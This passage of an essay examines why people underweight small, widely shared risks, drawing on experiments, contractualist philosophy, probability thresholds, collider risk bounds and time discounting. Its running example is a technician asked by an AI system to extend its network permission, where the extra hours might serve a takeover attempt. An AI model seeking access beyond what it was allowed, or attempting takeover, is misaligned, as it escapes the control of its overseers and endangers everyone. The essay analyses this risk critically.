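Because of the ceiling, a fixed total loss counts for less when it is divided among more people. If one payer loses 12 tokens, the loss counts as 0.2 × 12, or 2.4, setting ρ aside. If forty payers lose 0.3 tokens each, the total is the same, but it counts as only 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. With enough payers, it counts for nearly nothing. Schumacher and his co-authors use this to explain how a person with one set of preferences can both give money to a beggar and cheat on her taxes.

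They built the model to match their data, so its fit to the average choices doesn't independently support it. A few of their games do test how dividing a cost affects choices, though the paper mostly leaves them aside. In one, each unit cost the payers 1.5 tokens in total, regardless of their number. Average provision was 5.03 units when one payer bore the whole cost, 5.80 when three shared it and 6.38 when six did. In another pair of games, in which the decider gained nothing, students provided 3.27 units when each unit cost three payers 1 token each, and 6.30 when it cost forty payers 0.1 tokens each. They provided almost twice as much with forty payers even though the total cost per unit was higher, at 4 tokens rather than 3, as Jones's "concentration of effect" would predict. This result is closer to the technician's case than the main result is, because it separates how thinly the cost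 is spread from the number of people.

The ceiling may disappear when people consider groups of different sizes. Schumacher and his co-authors mention a 2007 experiment by James Andreoni in which each subject made giving decisions for several group sizes, which drew their attention to the number of recipients. The Munich students saw only one group size. When each recipient got the same amount regardless of group size, the value Andreoni's subjects placed on a gift grew roughly as the number of recipients to the power of 0.68, so doubling the recipients made the gift worth about 1.6 times as much to the giver.

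### Robbing sixteen people

In a different game, people readily took from a crowd when the gain was large. Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ritschel (2022), in *Generous with individuals and selfish to the masses*, let each "robber" take up to half the earnings of 16 other participants, worth about €100. More than half took the maximum and almost nobody declined, although the same people voluntarily shared €10 with a single stranger. Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, repeated the game with students in Innsbruck, and 68.3 percent took the maximum, compared with 56.3 percent in the original study. When robbers could take everything, students deciding alone took 69 percent on average, and finance professionals 64 percent. Having to agree with a partner made no clear difference.

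Unlike Schumacher's games, the robbery always had 16 victims, so it can't show that people ignore the number of victims. The harm wasn't spread thinly either, since each victim could lose half of their earnings. The robbers may simply have found €100 harder to resist than €10. Springer Nature Communities' *Selfish to the Masses* suggests that people compare themselves with the average of the others. Someone who keeps all of a €10 pot leaves the other person with nothing. A robber who takes half of what 16 people have gains much more but leaves each of them with something, so the robbery looks less unequal.

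### Is it worse to harm more people?

The deciders and robbers were choosing for themselves, but Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter Morris McDonnell studied how people judge someone else who has harmed a few victims or many. Their 2011 paper reported that harming more people made a crime seem less severe, which they called the scope-severity paradox.

Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox* summarizes work by Nordgren and McDonnell in which 60 participants read about a financial adviser who had betrayed his clients. Participants considered the crime significantly less serious when it had 30 victims than when it had three, and they imagined a typical victim in less detail. When the researchers gave the victims more identity, people no longer judged the crime less serious when it had more victims, but they still didn't punish the adviser more for harming more clients. Nordgren and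 McDonnell also looked at 136 American jury verdicts in poisoning cases from 2000 to 2009, and found that juries imposed higher punitive damages on defendants who had harmed fewer people. The verdicts were real decisions rather than responses to a story, but poisonings with many victims probably differ from those with few in other ways, such as how badly each person was hurt.

No direct replication of these experiments appears to exist. The closest study is *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, in which Daffie Konis and three co-authors told 127 people about a dentist who postpones treating patients in pain so that he can go fishing. Average support for suspending or suing him was 5.72 when he let down one patient, 3.23 when he let down three and 4.15 when he let down ten. Participants thought adequate compensation was $2,562 for a single patient, $981 for each of three and $1,444 for each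 of ten. The total he would owe therefore rose with the number of patients, even though people were less inclined to punish him for letting down several patients than for letting down one.

The dentist might deserve more blame for abandoning a single patient because he could have treated one person and still gone fishing. Konis and her co-authors therefore ran a second experiment, in which an adviser neglects to sell falling shares. He could have avoided the harm equally easily for one client or five. People again rated the harm and guilt higher for a single client (6.34) than for five unconnected clients (5.55). But they were rating what each client had suffered, so this is weaker evidence that they thought the whole act less bad when it harmed five.

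These results support Nordgren and McDonnell only in part. Blame for the dentist fell between one patient and three, and the small rise from three to ten may be due to chance, whereas Nordgren and McDonnell found the drop between three victims and 30. Their explanation, that a crowd's members are harder to picture, is also doubtful. In a third experiment, Konis and her co-authors gave 81 students false feedback on a test and then told them about the deception. Students who learned that others had also been deceived felt less wronged than those who thought they were the only ones, even though they were judging a wrong done to themselves and so had no trouble picturing the victim.

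Grolleau, Ibanez and Mzoughi (2020), in *Is a 'Bad Individual' more Condemnable than Several 'Bad Individuals'?*, found no clear sign of a similar paradox in 779 responses, but they varied the number of wrongdoers, not victims, so their result isn't a failed replication. The safest reading is that people who see one case at a time often fail to condemn a wrong more strongly for having more victims, and sometimes condemn it less. Comparing cases partly corrects this, as it did with rescues. Geiser (2022), in *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, reports that people who judge the greater of two wrongs first then condemn the lesser almost as strongly, because they don't want to seem to play it down.

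### What each person could object to

Ignoring the number of people affected may not always be a mistake. Schumacher and his co-authors cite a survey in which about half the respondents thought a poor person should not lose £1, no matter how many rich people would each gain £100 as a result. These respondents refused to let small benefits add up, and some philosophers think they were right.

T. M. Scanlon gave this refusal a theoretical basis, called contractualism. On his view, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each objection has to come from one person on her own behalf, and people with weak objections can't combine them into a strong one. Scanlon imagined a technician at a television station who is trapped under equipment and receiving painful shocks, while millions watch a football match that the station would have to interrupt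 to free him. Scanlon thought the station should free the technician however many people are watching.

Missing fifteen minutes of football is a small harm that is certain to happen. Death is a large harm, even when it is unlikely, so treating a small chance of it as a small burden needs a further argument. Frick (2015) gives one in *Contractualism and social risk*. He defends ex ante contractualism, the view that people's objections in risky situations should depend on what each of them could expect beforehand. On this view, someone exposed to a one-in-a-million chance of death has a complaint about a millionth as strong as that of someone who is sure to die.

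Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. A second would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection but otherwise fail, so about 1,000 children would die. A parent thinking only of her own child could reasonably choose the second vaccine. Since every parent could reason the same way, Frick concludes that a health authority can justify that choice to each of them.

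Frick's critics answer that some children are certain to die. With a million children and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure for each, the chance that all survive is effectively zero. Those who die would otherwise have had a limp, and each can object to the policy because she dies under it. The ex post view judges a policy by how people actually end up, so it shouldn't matter that nobody can name these children in advance. If a blood test could identify the 1,000 children who would die, Frick's view would forbid the vaccine, although the same number would die without the test. A government could then make the vaccine permissible, on his view, by not running the test. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* concludes that contractualists should adopt the ex post view, because Frick's has consequences they would find very hard to accept.

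The ex post view also has awkward consequences. Air travel and road building are certain to kill somebody eventually, and no single passenger's convenience matters as much as a death. If the victim's complaint counts in full, a contractualist who refuses to add up the convenience of millions seems bound to forbid both.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a compromise in which a low objective chance of harm weakens a complaint, but mere ignorance of who will suffer does not. If the children's genes already determine which of them the vaccine will fail, those children have a full complaint even if no test can identify them. If the outcome is still open, the complaint weakens as the probability of harm falls. The technician would have trouble applying this because she doesn't know which kind of uncertainty she faces. The system may already be disposed to use the extra hours for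 a takeover attempt that would succeed, and the one-in-a-million figure would then reflect only her ignorance.

Barbara Fried, a legal scholar at Stanford University, thinks contractualists can't account for risk without giving up what makes their theory distinctive. They tend to set out their principles with cases in which someone is sure to be harmed, but in advance hardly any conduct is sure to harm anyone. Even a person who points a gun at somebody's head and pulls the trigger can't be certain that it is loaded. Risk is therefore the normal case, and a theory of wrongful harm has to handle it first. Forbidding every act that might seriously harm someone would rule out nearly everything people do. Contractualists could instead permit acts whose risks are reasonable given their benefits, but Fried argues that they would then, in effect, be adding up harms and benefits.

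Her second point seems too strong against Frick, because his view gives different answers from adding up the harms. Suppose one programme would remove a 5 percent risk of death from each of 1,000 people, and another would remove a one-in-10,000 risk from each of a million. The first would prevent 50 deaths on average and the second 100. Frick's view favours the first, since the people it would help have the strongest claims. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose highlighted this tension between helping those most at risk and saving the most lives. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) argues that ex ante contractualism matches people's intuitions in many such cases, but doubts that it can match all of them or provide a complete ethics of risk.

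Even if Frick is right, his argument gives the technician limited support, because a weak complaint still prevails when nothing outweighs it. The children in his example take their small risk in exchange for protection from a limp, while people exposed to the technician's risk get nothing for it. Suppose each of them would accept a one-in-a-million chance of death for $10. On Frick's view, the technician should still refuse the system's request unless refusing would burden her or someone else by more than the equivalent of $10, and letting a permission expire at midnight is almost no burden.

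But if refusing would cost her $11, the same view seems to permit her to go ahead. Avoiding the risk would be worth $10 to each person, or $82 billion across 8.2 billion people. A theory that compares her $11 only with each person's $10 can't include that total.

### When one event would kill everyone

The objection that someone is certain to die applies fully to the pollutant in the earlier factory example, which would kill about 8,200 people, but not to the technician's favour. If a takeover would kill everyone, the chance that her favour kills any particular person is the same as the chance that it kills anyone at all, one in a million. The disagreement between Frick and his critics therefore loses most of its importance here, and the technician can truthfully say that she isn't sacrificing some people for the convenience of others.

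That makes the favour look better than the pollutant, but it also exposes a problem for both views. Another act might have a one-in-a-million chance of killing one stranger and no chance of killing anybody else. The stranger's complaint would be exactly as strong as that of each person the takeover would kill. If complaints can't be combined, nobody has a stronger objection to the risk to humanity than the stranger has to the risk to him. Contractualists can use numbers to choose between two acts when the complaints are otherwise equal, as Scanlon does, so they can tell the technician to prefer risking the stranger. They have more trouble explaining why she should give up more to avoid the risk to humanity than to avoid the risk to the stranger. Most people would think she should, which is a strong reason to doubt that only individual complaints matter.

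Common fate also removes some of what makes ordinary risks acceptable. People who accept the dangers of traffic benefit from it themselves, and those who are injured can often claim compensation. A takeover that killed everyone would offer its victims neither benefit nor compensation. The technician shares the danger, which makes her conduct less unfair than if she had exempted herself, but her willingness to risk her own life doesn't mean that anyone else has consented.

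Finally, the favour exposes each person to the whole risk instead of dividing it among everyone. If a lottery picks one person out of a million to die, each person's risk is one in a million, and adding another million people halves it. With the favour, each person's risk would be one in a million whether humanity consisted of 8.2 billion people or a single village. The risk to each is small only because a takeover is unlikely to result. Someone who discounts the favour because its effects are improbable, and again because they are spread over many people, has counted the improbability twice.

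## Small and uncertain chances of harm

In the experiments behind prospect theory, the standard psychological theory of risky choice, people gave small chances more weight than they deserved. The theory therefore implies that the technician would give too much weight to the small chance of her favour leading to a takeover, so the low probability doesn't explain why she thinks little of the favour.

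### A formula that magnifies small chances

In the version of the theory that Tversky and Kahneman (1992) set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which usually differs from the outcome's probability. Psychologists call this departure probability weighting. For losses, the weight w of a probability p is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

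If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If δ is somewhat below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little.

To estimate δ, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of sure amounts, to find the sure amount each student considered equivalent to the gamble. A 1 percent chance of losing $400 costs $4 on average, but the students' median answer was that it was as bad as losing $14 for certain. The median δ for losses was 0.69. The table shows the resulting weights.

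| True chance | Weight | Weight divided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0084 | 8.4 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000072 | 72 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.00000013 | 1,260 |

If the technician weighted a one-in-a-million chance this way and cared about every death equally, she would mind the favour as much as the certain death of nearly 600,000 people, 72 times the 8,200 expected deaths. But if her concern grew only as the square root of the number of deaths, as in the earlier example with α at 0.5, the same weight would make the favour seem as bad as 43 certain deaths. So even a person who greatly exaggerates the chance of harm can be far too little concerned about it.

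The bottom rows of the table deserve little trust. The students' gambles had probabilities between 1 and 99 percent, and Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only from 5 to 95 percent. One in a million is ten thousand times smaller than the smallest chance they tested. Near zero the formula is practically p^0.69, so the exaggeration grows without limit as the chance shrinks. The formula implies that people react to one in ten billion as if it were one in eight million, which is hard to believe. Tversky and Kahneman also thought their theory unlikely to be accurate in detail.

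The students also knew the exact odds, which the technician doesn't. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people treat uncertain events differently from gambles with known odds, and cited a study in which people preferred to bet on subjects they knew well. Someone might refuse the favour simply because they dislike unknown odds, but a person who wants to grant it may use the uncertainty as a pretext for picking the lowest estimate that seems respectable.

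### Rounding to zero

When Kahneman and Tversky first presented prospect theory in 1979, they wrote that people either ignore highly unlikely events or overweight them, and that people often simplify a choice by discarding extremely unlikely outcomes before weighing anything. In 1993 Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey found both reactions in a laboratory study in which people bid for insurance against unlikely losses. Some bid nothing and others bid well above the average loss.

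An average is therefore a poor guide to any one person. The technician might ignore a one-in-a-million chance or give it far too much weight. If half of a group ignored such a chance and the other half gave it 144 times its proper weight, the group's average would match the formula exactly, though nobody behaved as the formula describes.

Learning about risks from experience can also lead people to give a small chance of harm less weight. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave six choices between gambles to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of the students read the odds. The others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one to play for money. One problem offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Among students who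 had read the odds, 64 percent took the sure loss, as would be expected if they overweighted the small chance of the larger loss. Among those who had pressed the buttons, 28 percent did. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

Students typically pressed each button about seven times, and someone who draws seven times will miss an outcome with a 10 percent chance 48 percent of the time. In 78 percent of cases, students saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that this could explain the whole result. On their account, the students weighed what they saw in the usual way but had seen an unrepresentative sample. Barron and Ursino argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that the effect goes beyond sampling error. In other experiments,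 people repeatedly chose between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first they preferred the sure loss, but most had switched to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback.

For the technician, the cause matters less than the number of cases she would need to see to judge the risk. Suppose she has granted a hundred such requests and nothing has gone wrong. If each had carried a risk of one in 10,000, there would still have been a 99 percent chance of no harm. Her record therefore can't help her distinguish that risk from one in a million, although it may well make her feel safer. She also can't learn from other people's experience of a takeover, because there hasn't been one, and a takeover that killed everyone would leave no survivors to learn from it.

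The rare events in the Technion experiment had probabilities between 2.5 and 20 percent, so applying the result to smaller probabilities requires almost as much extrapolation as applying the weighting formula. Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports the result. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) reports that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance when there has been no recent flood. It also reports that many people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, but the share who hold it declines as memories fade.

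### When people think only of the outcome

When a danger frightens people, they concentrate on how bad the outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. For example, many Americans stopped flying after the attacks of September 2001, including some who accepted that the risk was very small.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee demonstrated the effect by asking people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. People typically offered $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For a less frightening risk, the loss of $20, they offered $1 and $18. The prospect of pain made people willing to pay more to avoid the small chance and less to avoid the large one, as if they noticed only whether the shock was possible.

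Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser later tested risks closer in size to the technician's. Reason's *Fear Factor* reports that students who had read an emotional account of cancer would pay four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of it. When Sunstein and Zeckhauser vividly described cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water, people offered about as much to avoid the lowest risk as to avoid one ten times higher.

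The technician could also worry too little, though these results might suggest the opposite. Sunstein says that people who neglect probability may treat a real risk as nonexistent, even when the chance of harm over a lifetime is far from trivial. If a danger arouses no feeling, people may not notice the difference between a chance of one in a million and one in a thousand. Sunstein adds that people attend more to probability when they can see what they would lose by neglecting it, and he expects frequent flyers to pay less than others to reduce the risk of a crash.

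Whether the technician feels anything probably depends on what she pictures. A colleague who described the death of her children in a takeover might frighten her into refusing a request that carried no risk. A message about extending a network permission describes no harm and resembles dozens of others she has handled. The experiments don't settle whether people overweight or underweight a risk like hers, but she is most likely to work in the conditions that favour neglect, which are a long run of uneventful nights and a dull request.

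### Are some chances too small to count?

Others have proposed rounding small chances down to zero, as the technician may do with one in a million. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below one in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men don't worry about dying before tomorrow. The mathematician Émile Borel later set the limit at one in a million for an individual, but he thought it should be about a billion times lower for events on the scale of the whole Earth, because so many people are exposed. His proposal therefore doesn't support the technician in ignoring a one-in-a-million chance of global harm.

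The modern case for ignoring small chances starts from a problem with expected value. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible endings adds $1 to the average payout, so a player guided by expected value should pay any price to play. Hardly anyone would pay even $50. A player who ignores every chance below one in a million counts only the first 19 endings and values the game at $19, which sounds much more sensible.

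Nicholas Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, defended this practice in 2014. He argued that deciding is a practical activity, and that no norm for a practical activity can demand infinite precision. An engineer told to cut a rod one metre long satisfies the instruction if the rod's length is within some tolerance. Likewise, Smith argued, a person can decide rationally while ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some positive threshold. He allows the threshold to vary with the context, and he permits people to ignore outcomes below it but doesn't require them to.

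Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people should ignore sufficiently small chances because they live only once. The usual reason for following expected value is that gains and losses even out over many gambles. But a person who keeps giving up real goods for one-in-a-quadrillion chances of something wonderful won't live long enough for them to even out, and will almost certainly have a worse life. Monton put his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion.

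Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists both papers as examples of anti-fanaticism, the view that tiny chances of enormous outcomes shouldn't determine what people do. The view is attractive, but it doesn't clearly cover the technician. Her one-in-a-million chance is two billion times Monton's threshold, and the outcome, though terrible, is not so unimaginably large that expected value reasoning leads to implausible conclusions. Monton's reason also concerns a person who gambles with her own life, while the technician would be gambling with everybody's. If many people take such risks, the losses may come even though each of them lives only once.

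Smith's tolerance could in principle be wide enough to let us ignore a one-in-a-million chance. But an engineer's tolerance depends on what the rod is for, and an error that is harmless in a curtain rail could bring down an aircraft. The stronger Smith's reason for letting context set the threshold, the harder it is to justify a high threshold when the outcome is everyone's death.

#### Two replies

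In a 2020 paper, Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson argued that no such threshold belongs in a theory of how people should decide. Suppose a machine is certain to kill a man at one of ten million possible moments, picked at random. His chance of dying at any given moment is one in ten million. A person who compares each of these outcomes separately with a threshold of one in a million can therefore ignore a certain death.

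The obvious fix is to add up all the ways the man could die before applying the threshold. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that ordinary people generally can't do this, because they would need to know every way an act might cause a given harm, including those too improbable to notice. The threshold was supposed to spare them that work. This is a strong objection to any threshold that people apply one outcome at a time, but it is weaker against Smith, who could say that adding up the chances roughly is also within tolerance.

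Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas described a different difficulty in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then for one that gives a hundred years with 99.9 percent of that probability, and so on. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them she has less than one chance in 10^21 of living through the night.

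Anyone who thinks she should have stopped has to name an exchange at which no gain, however large, was worth a very slightly lower chance. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory with this consequence timid, and a theory that approves of every exchange reckless. The remaining option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They find all three options hard to accept, so their paper isn't an argument for expected value either.

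A strict probability threshold produces an equally odd jump when applied to harms. If the threshold is one in a million, a 1.01-in-a-million chance of killing one stranger counts against an act, but a 0.99-in-a-million chance of killing everyone doesn't count at all. Defending this result would require a very strong argument that such a small difference in probability matters more than the other 8.2 billion lives at risk.

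### A thousand acts below the threshold

Lundgren and Stefánsson's machine divides one harm among many outcomes. A risk can also be divided among many acts. Suppose the technician ignores any added risk below one in 100,000. Her favour adds one in a million, so it passes easily, and so does the same favour on the next night. If the risk each time is r and the nights are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N nights is

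1 − (1 − r)^N

which is the formula Thorstad uses for the cumulative risk over many periods. With r at one in a million and N at 1,000, the result is 0.0009995, or about one in a thousand. That is a hundred times her threshold and amounts to about 8.2 million expected deaths, though she was entitled to ignore every act that contributed to it.

She can get the same result by dividing a single night into minutes. If six hours of network access add one in a million to the chance of harm, each minute adds about one in 360 million. Under a threshold of one in 100 million, she may not grant the six hours at once but may grant them one minute at a time, even though the only difference is where she decides that one act ends and the next begins.

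One response is to apply the threshold to the total risk. With a limit of one in 100,000, she could grant ten favours but not an eleventh. But the eleventh adds no more risk than the first did, so it's unclear why she should refuse that one. And if a thousand different technicians each grant one favour, none of them can apply the threshold to the total without knowing what the other 999 are doing.

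Counting expected deaths avoids this difficulty because they can be added, and the total is the same however the favours are divided into acts. A thousand favours at 8,200 expected deaths each come to 8.2 million, apart from a small correction for overlap. Expected deaths may still be the wrong standard for other reasons, such as those illustrated by the St Petersburg game. But someone who prefers a threshold needs to explain which acts should be counted together.

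A more modest defence is that people have limited attention and can't examine every remote possibility. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. Nobody could cross a street if they had to investigate that chance first. This is a reason not to go looking for tiny risks, but the technician already knows about hers. She also saves no effort by ignoring it, because the permission expires if she does nothing.

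### The collider bounds

Physicists have actually had to decide what chance of destroying the Earth is acceptably small. According to a 1959 magazine interview, Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, said he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or the oceans had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the question at Los Alamos, later said that Compton must have made the figure up and that it was far too large. Taken as a limit on total risk, Compton's figure would allow the technician only three favours.

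A better documented case arose in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle of matter that would fuse with ordinary atomic nuclei, grow and eventually consume the planet. Two groups of physicists examined the risk, and both gave theoretical arguments that such particles couldn't arise, which most physicists found convincing. Both groups also used astronomical evidence to set limits on the risk. The Moon has survived similar collisions, caused by cosmic rays, for 4.5 billion years.

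In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied these limits by a world population of six billion. The table lists his figures beside the physicists' words. The 600,000 figure comes from applying the same multiplication to the Brookhaven group's first version.

| Upper limit on the risk over ten years | How its authors described it | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
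|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 million (Dar and colleagues) | "a safe and stringent upper bound" | 120 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Busza and colleagues, first version) | "a comfortable margin of error" | 600,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (Busza and colleagues, revised) | No judgement | 60,000 |

These are upper limits, not estimates. The true risk may well have been zero, and Kent says it was if current theory is correct. He objects to the claim that the limits were reassuring by themselves. To test that claim, he asks whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly as high as the limit. An experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public would never have received permission, and he guesses that most people would allow fewer than ten deaths.

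The comparison assumes, first, that a gamble with lives is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives and, second, that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. Most people's reactions to large numbers violate the second premise, but Kent is describing what a responsible policy would assume, and a government that valued each life less in a larger disaster would have to justify doing so. Contractualists have a better reason to object to the first premise, since 120 certain deaths would produce 120 full complaints and the collider would almost certainly produce none.

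Alvaro de Rujula, who worked on the analysis by Dar and colleagues, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. His view is understandable, since a risk of 1 in 50 million is about an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, and people still go swimming. But a swimmer risks only one life, usually their own, rather than everyone's.

Dar and colleagues also made a mistake that illustrates how badly people intuitively judge a risk divided into many small ones. They wrote that, under their limit, the collider could safely run for 500 million years, which is equivalent to 50 million runs of ten years each. If every run carried the maximum risk of 1 in 50 million, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63 percent.

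#### How small would be small enough?

Kent looked at British rules for storing nuclear waste, under which a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people was unacceptable. Scaled up to the whole population, that standard allows a yearly risk of extinction of at most about one in a million billion (10^15). The technician's favour carries, in one night, a billion times the risk allowed for a whole year. Kent considers even lower limits if future generations count as well.

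Critics told Kent that he had ignored the benefits of the research. He partly agreed, but said that benefits could show only that a risk was worth taking, not that it was negligible. Others proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below the natural risk from large asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent answered that everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway, yet nobody would accept that as a defence from an industry that killed 10,000 people a year. Even if the asteroid test were sound, the technician couldn't use it, because a single favour a year would carry a thousand times the risk it allows.

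Another problem is that a very low estimate of risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent observed that researchers normally dismiss a hypothesis with a 1 percent chance of being right. When the question is whether an experiment could end the world, he thought even a one-in-a-million chance of error was alarmingly high. Suppose the technician's company has an analysis that puts the added risk at one in a trillion, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the analysis is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 1 percent. The overall risk is then about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of error.

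### The taxi driver and the bridge

Häggström, a mathematician, applies these questions to the release of new AI models. He imagines riding in a taxi with his two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason not to release a system that might kill everyone, because far more lives are at stake, nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, and the people at risk, unlike the taxi passengers, have not been asked.

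The example is persuasive partly because 1 percent is a large risk for each passenger. The jump would cause 0.04 expected deaths, and the technician's favour would cause about 200,000 times as many. Yet most people would surely find the jump more shocking. If the driver proposed a manoeuvre with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, many passengers would agree to it to save five minutes. They would accept the same personal risk that the favour imposes on everyone. The favour is so much worse because it exposes far more people to that risk.

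Häggström multiplies one in a million by eight billion and gets 8,000 deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". A chance of one in 10,000, which some people in debates about AI have called acceptable for a new model, would give 800,000. He doesn't regard such a calculation as decisive, because multiplying very small probabilities by very large harms leads to the difficulties that Beckstead and Thomas describe. He is right about the general problem, but his own figures are much less extreme than he implies. Regulators already work with risks of one in a million, and eight billion is the number of people who actually exist.

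A company could more plausibly reply that its model also has benefits. If a new model added one in 10,000 to the risk of human extinction but reduced the risk of extinction from pandemics by two in 10,000, releasing it would save 800,000 lives on average. The case for release would then depend on whether those two figures were right, and the company that supplied them would have an interest in the answer. The technician can't make this reply, because extending the permission doesn't protect anyone.

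The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI, and put his own at 2 percent. He meant this for AI development as a whole, and some leaders of AI companies have given higher estimates of the danger. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release. A company that accepted 2 percent for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and its competitors could do the same. After 35 releases at 2 percent each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

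## Harm that lies years ahead

Another reason for the technician to feel at ease is that a takeover probably wouldn't happen for years. The formula for expected deaths counts a death in ten years as much as a death tonight, but many people would give the later death less weight. Giving an outcome less weight the later it comes is called time discounting. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that people do this for very different reasons. They may doubt that a distant outcome will happen, or they may care less about it merely because it is late. Economists usually try to sum up all these reasons in a single number.

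### Two formulas for delay

In the standard model, an outcome loses the same proportion of its weight every year. If r is the yearly discount rate, an outcome t years away has a weight of

1 / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a harm ten years away keeps 74 percent of its weight and one a hundred years away keeps 5 percent. Paul Samuelson introduced this exponential model in 1937. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way and didn't offer the model as a guide to what they should do, but economists soon used it both to describe behavior and to guide decisions.

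In experiments, people's choices often fit a hyperbolic curve better:

1 / (1 + kt)

With k at 0.1, a harm ten years away keeps half its weight and one a hundred years away keeps 0.09. The weight drops quickly at first and then more slowly. When Richard Thaler asked people in 1981 how much they would want later in place of $15 now, their median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. Those answers imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent.

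A person who discounts hyperbolically can change her mind as a date approaches. Suppose k is 0.2 per day. She then prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only about $92 to her today. If the payments are instead 30 and 31 days away, they are worth about $14.30 and $15.30 to her, so she prefers to wait for the larger one. With exponential discounting, her preference would never switch. Similarly, the technician might decide in the morning to refuse any request from the system but grant one at night, when the relief of not having to refuse is immediate and the takeover is still remote.

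Most of this research concerns small sums of money that people hope to receive. Frederick and his co-authors report that people discount large amounts less than small ones and losses less than gains. In many studies, a substantial share of people would rather take a loss immediately than later. If the same held for catastrophes, people would discount a takeover only slightly for being years away, but results about traffic fines and prize money are weak evidence for that.

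### Lives saved now and lives saved later

For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone, asking people to choose between saving lives now and saving lives later. In a typical question, two pollution programmes cost the same, but one would save 100 lives now and the other 200 lives in 25 years. The interviewers then changed the number of future lives and asked again, to estimate how many each person considered equal to one life today.

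The table gives the median answers, along with the numbers that the hyperbolic formula produces if k is 0.2.

| Years until the rescue | Future lives equal to one life today | Hyperbolic formula, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 25 | 6 | 6 |
| 50 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 44 | 21 |

The formula fits people's answers very well up to 50 years but not beyond. The answers come from three separate surveys, however, so neither result is very reliable. No single exponential discount rate comes close to fitting the answers. If people kept discounting at the rate they applied to the first five years, they would value one life today as much as about 17 million lives a hundred years from now.

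Answers also varied widely around the medians. Given a choice between saving 100 lives now and 7,000 in a hundred years, 47 percent of people chose the 100. About 10 percent preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer lives, and some of them mentioned a responsibility to future generations.

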